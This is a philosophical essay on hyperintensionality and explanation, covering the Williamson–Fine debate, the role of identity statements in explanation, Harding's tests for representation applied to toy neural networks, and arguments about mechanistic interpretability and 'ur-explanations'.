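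Michael Scriven tied causes more closely to explanations, calling a cause a kind of "explanatory factor". Rosenberg, who quotes this view in *Concrete occurrences vs. explanatory facts*, suspects that it commits Scriven to there being no causes where nobody asks for or offers an explanation. Stern's proposal does not have this consequence if we combine it with Davidson's distinction. The hurricane would have caused the catastrophe even if nobody had been left to discuss it.

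The speech-act account works less well for mathematics. The fact that 2 is prime doesn't explain why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, however it is worded and however much the listener knows. A defender can reply that an act of explaining succeeds only if the speaker gives a relevant answer, but she then needs an account of relevance that distinguishes one necessary truth from another. The choice of expression would no longer fully account for explanatory differences.

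### Concepts as the source of the difference

Darragh Byrne and Naomi Thompson (2019) attribute the difference to our concepts. They accept that we need hyperintensional language to describe the world accurately, but deny that the world itself is hyperintensional. Lenta quotes them as saying that "hyperintensionality derives from features of representations". On this conceptualist view, even an expert's concepts could require hyperintensional distinctions.

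Their model is Gottlob Frege's theory that an expression has a *sense*, a way of presenting what it stands for. Lenta points out that it is necessary that 10 = 10, but it doesn't seem necessary that the number of his fingers = 10. "10" and "the number of Lenta's fingers" stand for the same number, so the number alone can't account for the difference. A Fregean says that the two expressions have different senses, and that "it is necessary that" is sensitive to sense.

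Byrne and Thompson then argue by analogy. They take Nolan to assume that if a subject has nothing to do with representation, a conceptualist can't explain why we need hyperintensional language to describe it. The matching assumption about intensional language seems false to them, because necessity has nothing to do with representation, yet Frege's theory uses senses to explain why we need intensional language to describe it. If conceptualism works for necessity, they question why it should fail when we need finer distinctions.

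Lenta replies that the same pattern of argument can support the opposite conclusion. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours, so on his theory intensional differences come from reality and not from representations. Takashi Yagisawa has extended this theory to include real impossible worlds. At some of them, Marilyn Manson and Brian Hugh Warner, who are actually one man, are two different men. By analogy, even the difference between believing something about Manson and believing it about Warner would come from reality. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the existence of a suitable theory of meaning can't settle where hyperintensionality comes from.

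He also doubts that the Fregean theory can be extended as far as conceptualists need. Byrne and Thompson say they are confident it can cover most cases, but they don't extend it themselves. Lenta considers a 2020 theory by Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring the most explicit attempt so far, but Skipper and Bjerring say that the metaphysical cases Nolan surveys are beyond its scope. His point about Manson and "because" applies here too, since the two names have different senses.

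These replies weaken the argument for conceptualism more than conceptualism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne and Thompson want to explain our hyperintensional language by saying what it is to describe and explain things in a given area. They could say that we conceive of a set as formed from its members, so we explain the set containing only Socrates by citing Socrates, and not the reverse. A defender of worldly differences will answer that we conceive of sets this way because they really do depend on their members. The conceptualist can reply that this claim is just another use of the concept. Neither can point to a possible world where the other's view gives the wrong result.

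### Vixens and female foxes

Timothy Williamson thinks many of the judgements behind this debate are mistaken. *Overfitting* means making a model so flexible that it fits the errors in the data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point on a graph, including points from a faulty instrument, but it usually predicts new measurements badly. In *Degrees of freedom* (2021), Williamson suggests that hyperintensional theories may overfit. Philosophers notice that swapping two necessarily equivalent statements seems to turn a truth into a falsehood, and they add a distinction to the theory to fit that judgement. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft chapter of his book on the subject, he compares such apparent counterexamples to fool's gold, since both need testing before we trust them.

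He offers a test for "because". Suppose Vera is a vixen, and compare these sentences:

- Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox.
- Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen.

The first sentence sounds right and the second sounds wrong. But "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Swapping "vixen" and "female fox" turns the first sentence into the second. So the two sentences have the same meaning and are either both true or both false, which means at least one of our verdicts is wrong.

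By the same reasoning, we can turn either sentence into "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a vixen". Anyone who agrees with Schnieder that "because" is asymmetric must call this false, since otherwise a fact would explain itself. So if the words are synonyms, even someone who firmly believes that explanation has a direction should say that the first sentence is false, although it sounds fine.

Williamson attributes the mistake to a heuristic, a quick way of answering a question that usually works but sometimes fails. When we believe both A and B, we accept "A because B" if B seems a good answer to the question "Why A?". More people know the words "female fox" than the word "vixen", so "She's a female fox" is a helpful answer to "Why is Vera a vixen?". The reverse answer is unhelpful, and we mistake its unhelpfulness for falsehood. Snow is more familiar than propositions, so he suspects that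 we make the same mistake when we accept that the proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, but reject the reverse.

In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (2026), his debate with Fine, Williamson uses "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds like a reasonable explanation, but "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds absurd. Against the earlier example, a believer in structured propositions could say that "female fox" has parts that "vixen" lacks, so the two expressions differ slightly in content. That objection doesn't apply here, because "furze" and "gorse" are both single words and neither defines the other.

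Fine accepts that "furze" and "gorse" have the same meaning, but he denies that this makes the sentences equivalent. He thinks the meaning of a sentence also depends on relations between the expressions in it. The language requires "furze" to apply to the same things both times it occurs in "furze is furze", but it doesn't require this of "furze" and "gorse". This reply doesn't obviously help with Vera, because both sentences about her contain the same two expressions, and a requirement that two expressions apply to the same things doesn't depend on their order. So a critic of Williamson probably needs different replies for the furze and Vera examples.

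Williamson accepts that heuristics are usually reliable and that their failures don't justify general scepticism. We still trust our eyes, even though optical illusions show that eyesight is fallible. The vixen example therefore makes our verdict about snow less secure, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. Some verdicts also don't seem to depend on familiar words. Even if mathematicians talked about Fermat's Last Theorem every day, we would still deny that 2's being prime explains it.

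### Cases without a "why?"

The "why?" heuristic can't explain away every apparent case of hyperintensionality, because some cases don't involve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "2 + 2 = 4" with "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". Both are true in all possible worlds, but they seem to differ in meaning because only one of them is about triangles. The comparison involves no why-question and no unfamiliar words. According to the encyclopedia, Francesco Berto argues that Williamson's approach isn't enough to defend the theory that a statement's content is just the set of possible worlds where it is true.

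Williamson explains such cases differently. "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" seems to be about Mary, and the same sentence with "John" in it seems to be about John. He argues that being about something is a feature of what people say, and that if we transfer it to the states of affairs they describe, we will wrongly conclude that these two logical truths report different states of affairs.

Fine answers that the difference can come from facts in the world. If the sentence about Mary is true, either her being guilty or her not being guilty makes it true, and neither fact concerns John. In a version of his ice-cream example about permission, Fine tells Johnny, "You may have ice cream." Having ice cream is logically equivalent to having ice cream or having both ice cream and chocolate, so Johnny claims that he may have chocolate as well. The argument is clearly bad, and Fine's explanation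 is that the longer description covers two ways of complying while the shorter one covers only one. He acknowledges arguments on the other side, but a defender of Williamson would need another heuristic to account for this case.

### The experiments

Williamson says that his heuristics are psychological hypotheses which "must live or die by psychological evidence". Several critics have assessed them on those terms, mostly in response to his 2020 book about conditionals. There he proposes that we judge "If A, then C" by supposing A and then judging C. He argues that this procedure sometimes leads to contradictions, so its verdicts aren't a safe guide to what "if" means.

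The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to both the logic and the psychology in Williamson's argument. Joseph Salerno (2022) argues that Williamson is wrong to call the procedure inconsistent for ordinary "if" sentences, and Berto (2025) argues the same for counterfactuals. Robert van Rooij and colleagues (2023) argue that Williamson misjudges the psychological evidence, and Berto (2022) argues that the evidence refutes Williamson's account of how we assess ordinary conditionals.

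Williamson thinks that all counterpossibles, or conditionals about impossible situations, are true. He therefore has to explain why people accept only one of the two claims about the 36-faced steel solid. He answers that people compare a conditional with its opposite and reject one because they accept the other. Ruth Byrne (2024), not the conceptualist Darragh Byrne, studied how people judge such conditionals, and the encyclopedia lists her study as an argument that the evidence refutes Williamson's account.

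If these critics are right, Williamson has a weaker case for dismissing the examples of counterpossibles in science. But their evidence concerns "if" rather than "because", the subject of the vixen argument. Even if the "why?" heuristic were refuted, Williamson could still argue that one of our verdicts is wrong, since that claim depends on synonyms and not on psychology. He would, however, lose his explanation of the mistake, and with it his main reason for thinking that we make the same mistake about snow.

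A more direct experiment would teach two groups of people the same pair of invented synonyms in opposite orders. If Williamson is right, each group should prefer to explain the word it learned second by the word it learned first, and the groups should disagree about which "because" sentence is true. A follow-up could test whether any amount of training reverses people's verdict about snow and the proposition that snow is white.

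### What finer distinctions cost

Even if some of the verdicts are reliable, a theory that accommodates them might be too complicated to be worth having. Williamson points out in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026) that possible-worlds theories transformed several fields in less than a decade, while hyperintensional theories still have no established framework after more than three decades. He adds that some hyperintensional theories are inconsistent unless restricted.

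One of his examples is the theory of structured propositions. Suppose that a proposition can be built in only one way, so that if two operations give the same result, they are the same operation applied to the same proposition. Applying "not" and then "Ann believes that" amounts to applying a single operation, "Ann believes that not". We can therefore reach the proposition that Ann believes it is not raining either by applying "Ann believes that" to "It is not raining" or by applying "Ann believes that not" to "It is raining". It follows from our assumption that "It is not raining" and "It is raining" are the same proposition, which is absurd. Fine responds by distinguishing basic operations from those we get by combining them, but Williamson finds the distinction arbitrary.

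Williamson and Fine also disagree about truthmakers. Williamson objects that specifying what makes a sentence false separately from what makes it true gives the theorist an extra thing to adjust. He imagines a language student who has learned exactly what would make a sentence true and complains that her teacher has done only half the job. Fine admits in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* (2026) that there is a real problem here. He proposes to work out what makes a simple sentence false from a relation of exclusion between states. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green. Its being red and round does not exclude its being green in the exact sense Fine needs, because its shape is irrelevant.

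Williamson regards exclusion as one more adjustable part of truthmaker theory. Fine replies that possible-worlds theories also have an adjustable part, the range of worlds that count as possible, and that changing it changes which statements are necessary. Fine would treat both as constants, like the speed of light, which nobody may adjust to fit the data. Williamson answers that people can be ignorant of a constant's value, and theorists can still adjust a theory by guessing different values. But he concedes that overfitting comes in degrees and that truthmaker theory is far from the worst case.

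A more complicated theory of content can also make other things simpler, such as the logic of conditionals. "If it rained, then if Ann went out, she would get wet" seems equivalent to "If it rained and Ann went out, she would get wet". In the debate, Fine claims that a possible-worlds theory can't allow conditionals inside conditionals and also preserve this equivalence in general, while his own theory can. In *A Granular Synthesis*, Jago recommends a compromise that draws more distinctions than possible worlds do but fewer than impossible worlds allow.

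### Swapping explanations of a network

Of the two serious explanations of why network F returns 0 on (1, 1), one says that both inputs are on and the other cites a hidden unit's value and output weight. For a conceptualist, replacing one with the other could still make a true "because" sentence false, since they use different concepts. Someone could be right to object to the replacement even if the mechanistic version recorded every fact about the network. Her objection would concern how we conceive of the network, so researchers would have no missing fact to find inside it.

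If we extend Stern's account to this case, the swap can affect whether a speaker manages to explain the output, even if it doesn't affect whether what she says about F is true. An engineer debugging the network may get what she needs from the unit's value and weight, while a child learning about exclusive-or may not. The version about inputs could be enough for the child but not for the engineer.

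Williamson holds that both versions cite the same proposition, so swapping them can change only how easily people understand the answer. But his view also implies that if both are true, so is the absurd explanation "F returns 0 on (1, 1) because seven is prime". He can still call that answer useless, because he wants "a clean cut between content and cognitive significance", and its uselessness is a matter of cognitive significance. For a fixed network, though, so is almost everything that researchers look for in an explanation.

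## What an identity statement does in an explanation

If two expressions stand for the same thing, swapping them should be harmless. Physicists seem to rely on this when they explain how a gas behaves in terms of its molecules. They take the temperature of the gas to be the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, which is the average energy of their motion. An *explanatory identity* is an identity statement like this used in an explanation. If researchers had such identities for neural networks, they could turn explanations in human concepts into mechanistic ones by substitution. But philosophers disagree about whether an identity explains anything by itself, and interpretability may not have identities of the right kind.

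### One pressure rise, explained twice

Suppose Ann leaves a sealed steel canister of helium next to a heater. The gas warms from 300 to 330 kelvin, and its pressure rises from 100 to 110 kilopascals. One explanation uses the gas law, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The volume and the number of molecules stay the same while the temperature rises by 10%, so the pressure also rises by 10%.

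In helium, the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, E, equals (3/2)kT, so we can replace kT in the first explanation with 2E/3. The law becomes pV = (2/3)NE, and the explanation is now that the pressure rose by 10% because the mean kinetic energy did. The identity covers only gases, because temperature takes other forms in other materials.

So far we have gained nothing, because the reader has to take the rewritten law on trust, just like the original gas law. But we can derive the rewritten law from mechanics. Suppose the canister is a cube with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed v. When it bounces off, its momentum changes by 2mv, and it returns to the same wall after 2L/v seconds, so its average force on the wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v), or mv²/L. The wall has area L², so this molecule contributes mv²/L³, or mv²/V, to the pressure. For all N molecules,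 pV is N times the average of mv². The molecules move equally in all three dimensions, so motion towards and away from this wall accounts for a third of their kinetic energy. The average of ½mv² is therefore E/3, the average of mv² is 2E/3, and pV = (2/3)NE.

The two versions let a reader derive different things. With the temperature version, Ann can read a thermometer and work out the new pressure even if she has never heard of molecules. With the molecular version, she can work out why the gas obeys this law rather than another, and that if the canister held only a handful of molecules, its walls would receive separate knocks instead of a steady push. But she can't derive anything about thermometers from mechanics alone. To answer "Why did the pressure rise when the temperature did?", she has to add that the temperature is the mean kinetic energy. So the molecular version can replace the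 temperature version without loss only if the reader keeps a statement that contains the word "temperature".

### Rewriting a fact or explaining it

According to Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that identities don't explain anything and only let us redescribe lower-level facts in a different vocabulary. Once we have used mechanics to explain why more energetic molecules push harder on the walls of a container, Kim would say that no further fact about the hotter gas needs explaining, because "the gas got hotter" and "its molecules gained kinetic energy" report the same fact.

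Ned Block replied that we explain facts under descriptions. Suppose physicists have explained why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their mean kinetic energy falls. To explain why water freezes when it cools, they also need three identities: water is H₂O, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and freezing is lattice formation. Block compares explaining with knowing. A person can know that a lattice formed without knowing that anything froze, and can likewise explain why the lattice formed without explaining why anything froze. He accepts that Kim is right about another sense of "explain", in which how we describe the fact doesn't matter.

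Philosophers call a place in a sentence *transparent* if swapping two names for the same thing there never makes a true sentence false, and *opaque* if it sometimes does. Morris points out that an identity can explain something only if explanation is opaque, because a true identity never takes us from one fact to a different one. The Lois Lane example suggested that explanation is transparent, because if Clark Kent's love of a museum explains why he is in New York, it also explains why Superman is there. Block can say that this example uses "explains" in its transparent sense.

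This creates a problem for anyone who wants to replace human concepts with mechanistic descriptions. If explanation is transparent and A is B, then B can replace A in any explanation, but the statement that A is B adds nothing. If explanation is opaque, that statement can do some of the explaining, in which case it has to stay in, but replacing A with B might turn a good explanation into a bad one.

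### Why accept an identity at all

A cautious physicist could say only that temperature and mean kinetic energy always rise and fall together. In 1966, Kim pointed out that no possible observation would confirm an identity without also confirming the corresponding correlation. So the reason for asserting the identity as well as the correlation has to come from something other than direct evidence.

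Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, find that reason in what the identity lets us explain. If temperature and mean kinetic energy are a single quantity, it is a mistake to ask what keeps them together, because the question assumes there are two. In the same 1966 paper, Kim wrote that a correlation "cries out for an explanation" but that it is nonsense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since these are two names for one Roman. According to *Explanatory Gap and Phenomenal Concepts* (2004), philosophers who identify mental states with brain states standardly reply that the question is mistaken in this way when asked how a brain state could be an experience.

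In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) think that explaining one kind of fact in terms of another takes more than this: someone who knew all the physical details would have to be able to deduce the facts we want explained, using only her grasp of the concepts involved. Morris gives the example of their treatment of water. We analyse "water" as the clear, odourless liquid around us, discover that H₂O is that liquid, and conclude that water is H₂O. If they are right, a clever enough reader of the molecular story about Ann's canister could work out the identity by herself, provided she understood the word "temperature". Block and Stalnaker deny that a good explanation needs such an analysis, and if they are right, she might have to accept the identity because of what it explains.

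The abstract of *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* presents a dilemma for people who infer that mental states are brain states because this would best explain why the two are correlated. Either the identity makes the correlation trivial, leaving nothing to explain, or the identity is itself an unexplained fact, no better than the unexplained laws that link mind and brain in rival theories. Block's approach partly avoids this dilemma, because his example explains why water freezes when cooled, which isn't trivial.

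Morris doubts that identities end why-questions. If "water is H₂O" means only that water is itself, it is too trivial to help explain freezing. If it means more, we can ask why it is true, and sometimes get an answer. One of his examples explains why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens by pointing out that each is Samuel Langhorne. This explanation involves three identities, and any two of them imply the third. Each could therefore help to explain the others, but in Schnieder's logic of "because", two truths can never explain each other. Morris admits that such explanations may be shallow, but he argues that the same worry applies to every explanation that uses an identity as a premise.

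Some philosophers argue instead that we can't explain identities because they couldn't have been false. Morris answers that mathematicians explain necessary truths all the time. If necessary truths couldn't be explained, researchers couldn't explain anything about what a fixed network computes, because every truth about what it computes is necessary.

### What it is to have a temperature

The gas example conflates two questions that Elliott Sober separates in a passage from *The Nature of Selection*, quoted in the blog post *Sober on Essentialist Explanations in Science* (2017). He suggests that a gas's kinetic energy explains what it is for the gas to have its temperature, but not why it has that temperature at that time. Ann's helium is at 330 kelvin because she left it next to a heater. Sober compares this to zebras that differ in fitness because their legs differ. Their leg structure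 explains what the difference in fitness consists in, but not how it arose.

According to Morris, the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben sees no such restriction and holds that we can explain why a gas has a certain temperature by citing the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Sober's view fits better with what people usually want to know. If Ann asks why the canister is hot and someone tells her how fast the molecules are moving, she can reasonably ask why they are moving so fast. Telling her about the heater would answer both questions.

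Sober's distinction allows a molecular explanation of the pressure rise, because pressure is not temperature. But it does mean that an identity between a human concept and part of a network would tell us what it is for the network to have a certain property. We would still need to look at the input or the training to find out why the network had that property.

### Identities as guesses that guide research

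In the accounts so far, scientists accept an identity after the evidence is in. *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* (McCauley and Bechtel, 2013) argues that they propose identities at the start of an investigation, as working hypotheses, because the two descriptions do not match yet. If A is B, then whatever is true of A is true of B, so each discovery about A becomes a prediction about B.

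Their main example is the search for the part of the brain responsible for vision. By the late nineteenth century, most researchers identified the visual centre with the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. In the Russo-Japanese War, a new kind of bullet left some soldiers blind in only part of their visual field, and Inouye used the locations of their wounds to work out which part of the lobe dealt with which part of the field. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in this region and found that they responded to bars of light at particular orientations. Responding to these bars is only a small part of seeing, so the original identity was wrong. Researchers then proposed more detailed identities, and by 1994 they had found at least 33 areas involved in vision.

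One of these areas is V4, where cells respond to the wavelength of light. If V4's normal activity is processing information about wavelength, then certain kinds of damage to it should disturb a person's experience of colour. McCauley and Bechtel treat this as an ordinary prediction that could fail, and they note that researchers still disagreed about whether V4 mainly processes colour. The evidence for an identity is indirect and builds up as hypotheses that depend on the identity succeed.

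Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, agrees that scientists test identities in this way, but he thinks philosophers have misunderstood what prompts scientists to propose them. James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves travel at almost exactly the speed of light, and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. He was trying to explain why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, not why they always occur together. Two properties can always occur together without being identical. Eronen's example is that an organism has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but the two properties are different. The same caution applies in interpretability, where researchers often begin by noticing that some activation is high whenever the input has a certain property.

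### What a direction in a network can be identical to

The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature of Ann's gas, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says of thermometers in general. But the thermometer only represents the temperature, whereas the mean kinetic energy *is* the temperature. Only identity allows substitution in an explanation. "The pressure rose because the mean kinetic energy rose" is a good explanation, but "the pressure rose because the mercury rose" is not, since pushing up the mercury by some other means would leave the gas as it was.

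Researchers make both kinds of claim about networks, and their wording can make it hard to tell which kind they mean. The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the point lies far along a certain direction, d, whenever the model receives a question about France. A researcher may then say that d represents France. She can't mean that d is France, because France has properties that d lacks, such as a coastline. d isn't the concept of France either, because people had that concept before anyone built the network. At most, the network's representation of France is d, or more exactly a high value along d.

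Philosophers call a thing that represents something the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. A street map's vehicle is a sheet of paper, and its content is the layout of the streets. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that machine-learning researchers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. "The France feature caused the answer" could therefore be about a direction or a country.

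If a representation is identical to a direction d, we can substitute one for the other in some explanations. If the model answered "Paris" because its representation of France was active, then it answered "Paris" because the value along d was high. But suppose the original explanation was that the model answered "Paris" because the question was about France. This explanation doesn't mention a representation, so d can't replace anything in it. Putting d in place of "France" gives the false claim that the question was about a direction. The substitution fails however accurately "France" describes what d responds to, because d is identical to the model's representation of France, not to France itself.

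### Testing whether a network represents something

Showing that a direction represents France at all takes work. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that philosophers had paid little attention to what people who work on language models mean by "representation". She proposes three conditions and a test for each. She describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

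Network F from the first section, which computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), is small enough to run through the tests by hand. Suppose its task is to return 1 when exactly one input is nonzero and 0 otherwise, and a researcher claims that its hidden layer represents the number of nonzero inputs. On binary inputs, the two hidden activations are (0, 0) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when exactly one is 1, and (2, 1) when both are 1.

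Harding's first condition, *information*, is that the activations must carry information about the property. One measure of this is the mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is our average uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations h. To test the condition, researchers train a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict the property from the activations, and check its predictions on new inputs. For F, a probe can read the number of nonzero inputs off the first hidden unit. For network G, which compares its two inputs, no probe could do this reliably, because G's hidden activations are (0, 0) both when neither input is on and when both are.

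*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the lists of numbers a language model computes for the words in a sentence contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A probe can therefore succeed by finding information that the network never uses.

Harding's condition of *use* requires that the network use the information a probe finds. To test this, researchers alter the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the way we would expect. In Harding's example, a model has to choose a verb after "the man with the children". If it goes from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to 50% for each, it was probably using information about whether the subject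 is singular. If it switches to "was" instead, the experiment has disturbed something else.

We can run a cruder version of this test on F by replacing the hidden layer's activations on every input with their average over the four binary inputs, which is (1, ¼). The activations then carry no information about the input, and F always outputs 1 − 2 × ¼ = ½, halfway between its two usual outputs.

The remaining condition is that the activations must be able to *misrepresent* the property. To test this, researchers take an input on which the network makes a mistake, move the activations towards the correct value, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun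 should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. F makes a similar mistake on (2, 0). Only one input is nonzero, but the hidden activations are (2, 1), as if both were, and F returns 0. If we change the activations to (1, 0), F correctly returns 1.

Some accounts don't require all three conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. Yetman has no separate condition for misrepresentation either. He considers four conditions jointly sufficient: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a mechanistic role in the behaviour.

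Whether or not representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation, anything that can misrepresent a property is distinct from that property. A thermometer can show the wrong temperature, but the mean kinetic energy of a gas can't misrepresent the gas's temperature, because it is the temperature. If F's hidden layer can misrepresent how many inputs are nonzero, then the state of the hidden layer is not the number of nonzero inputs. The stronger the evidence that a network's activations can misrepresent a property, the clearer it is that the activations and the property are distinct.

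### From a role to an identity

The remaining, more modest claim is that the network's representation of a property is identical to some set of activations. Harding's tests do not establish this either. The information test shows that the activations correlate with the property. The other two show that the activations play a causal role, in that they pass on information about the property and cause the network to make errors when that information is wrong.

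In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block describes how David Lewis would derive an identity from a causal role. If an analysis of the concept of pain shows that pain is the state with causal role R, and scientists discover that a certain brain state has role R, it follows that pain is that brain state. The argument depends on the analysis, so to use it here, we would have to know that a network's representation of France is, by definition, whatever meets Harding's conditions. But Harding explicitly declines to offer them as a definition.

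The argument also works only if exactly one thing fills the role. A network might have one set of activations that meets all three conditions at an early layer and another that meets them at a later layer. Each could represent France, but they can't both be *the* representation of France, because they aren't identical to each other. Harding notes that the same activations can also carry information about several properties, such as whether a noun is singular and how the words in a sentence depend on one another. If we identify each representation with its vehicle, the representations of these properties are a single representation. Yet a model that picks the wrong verb because it incorrectly represented whether the subject was singular has made a different mistake from one that incorrectly represented the structure of the sentence. We have to mention the content to say which mistake the model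 made.

The tests also can't distinguish between necessarily equivalent descriptions. A probe learns from a list of inputs labelled with the correct value of a property. On binary inputs, "exactly one input is on" and "the inputs differ" produce the same labels, so the same probe works for both. The hidden layers of F and G both carry this information, and both networks use it. Harding accepts that when experimenters can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the network represents. The number of inputs that are on is more useful to test, since a probe can find it in F but not in G.

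A claim that meets all of Harding's conditions can still be a good explanation. It might tell us that the value along d is high when a question is about France, that it makes "Paris" a more likely answer, and that the model would have answered differently if we had lowered it. But this claim describes what d does by mentioning France. A researcher who removed the country from the description would still have an account of how d affects the output, but she would no longer have said what d represents.

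## The case for replacing human concepts with mechanistic descriptions

If a researcher lowers the value along d and "Paris" becomes less likely, she has learned what that value does, whether or not she calls it a representation of France. Someone who wants to replace human concepts can argue that this effect on the output is the whole explanation, and that the word "France" only helps people keep track of which value produced it.

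She could mean any of three things by this. The most modest is that a mechanistic description is more *accurate* than an explanation in human concepts. A bolder claim is that it is *sufficient*, meaning that it fully explains how the network produced its output. The boldest is that it makes human concepts *dispensable*, meaning that we could answer all the same why-questions without them. The second claim can be true without the third. In Ann's helium example, mechanics was sufficient to explain why the molecules pushed harder on the walls, but she still needed the word "temperature" because she had asked about temperature.

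### The explanation as the mechanism itself

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver defended an *ontic* conception, on which explanations are things in the world, whereas we usually think of an explanation as something a person gives. On this view, the rock hitting the glass and the cracks spreading are the explanation of the broken window, and a sentence about the rock only describes that explanation. The word "explanation" therefore has this use as well as its uses for the act, the text and the content.

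On the ontic conception, the explanation of a network's output is the computation that produced it. This gives a quick answer to the problem about necessary truths. The fact that seven is prime doesn't explain why network F returns 0 on (1, 1), because no step of F's computation involves seven. F and G both return 1 on (1, 0), but the explanations differ because F adds its inputs and G subtracts them.

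But the ontic conception doesn't by itself favour mechanistic wording. If words only point to an explanation, "it recognised a question about France" might point to the computation as well as a list of activations does, just as "the event reported on this page of *The Times*" can pick out a hurricane. A defender of replacement therefore needs a further standard. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a paper on explainable AI, attributes to Craver the standard that a full mechanistic explanation specifies every part and operation that makes a causal difference, without gaps or placeholders. "Recognised" looks like a placeholder because it names the result of a process but not the process.

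Rabiza admits that descriptions of networks may not meet this standard either. They leave out the chips, and a computer usually has no separate physical part for each unit of the network. He suggests treating these descriptions as "mechanism sketches", which omit some of the structure on purpose. He also borrows a comparison with Turing machines from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, but its parts have functions, and their organised activity explains what it computes. This is a reasonable defence of treating networks as mechanisms, but it weakens the argument from completeness. If a researcher may leave out the chips because they make no difference to her question, someone with a different question may be able to leave out the weights.

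### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a network as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it is about the network, which gives a probability for each possible next word, and not about the larger system that picks a word or runs a web search. This excludes explanations based on the reasoning that a chatbot writes out.
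- *Ontic*: the things it mentions are real. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" fails, because there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but has no steps. Correlations, general laws and purposes fail too. "The heart exists to pump blood" doesn't tell us what the valves and muscles do.
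- *Falsifiable*: some observation could show that it is wrong.

Their ontic condition is weaker than Salmon and Craver's conception. It requires an explanation to mention real things, but the explanation can still be a text. The four conditions also don't rule out human concepts. "The model answered 'Paris' because it recognised a question about France" fails to meet them because it skips the steps between recognising the question and answering it. A longer explanation could mention countries and capitals at every step and still meet them, provided the network had states that represented countries and capitals.

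### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour before anyone studies it. They call this the *ur-explanation* and define it as the ideal explanation of what the network does on a range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's task is to extract it, and her interpretation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

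The ur-explanation is more than a record of the arithmetic. Such a record exists for every network and input. For F on (1, 1), it is 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This record includes every step and proves that F returns 0, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such records are typically poor explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a good explanation to compressed data. We can store an equation and a pendulum's starting conditions instead of a long table of its positions. A network that does well on new inputs has picked up similar regularities from its training data, and a good explanation would reveal them. Some networks only memorise answers or use unreliable shortcuts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the ur-explanations of these networks may not be interesting.

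### Does success show that there is one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that ur-explanations are real by adapting Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in things nobody can see, such as electrons. Putnam argued that it would be a miracle for our best scientific theories to predict new cases accurately if they were badly wrong. The theories are therefore probably close to the truth, and the things they describe probably exist.

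Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to the network, which they compare to a theory because it condenses past data and predicts new data. Its success would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so the representations are real and there is an ur-explanation to find. They then apply the argument to a researcher's interpretation of the network. If the interpretation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it would be a coincidence for the interpretation not to roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are real and unique.

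The argument about interpretations can go wrong if correct interpretations are rare. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 interpretations of a network, one of which is right. The right one passes their test, but so do 5% of the others, or about 50. An interpretation that passes has about a 1 in 51 chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of Putnam's argument, which avoids this fallacy. But no version can make up for a weak test, and they concede that the tests researchers use may be much too weak.

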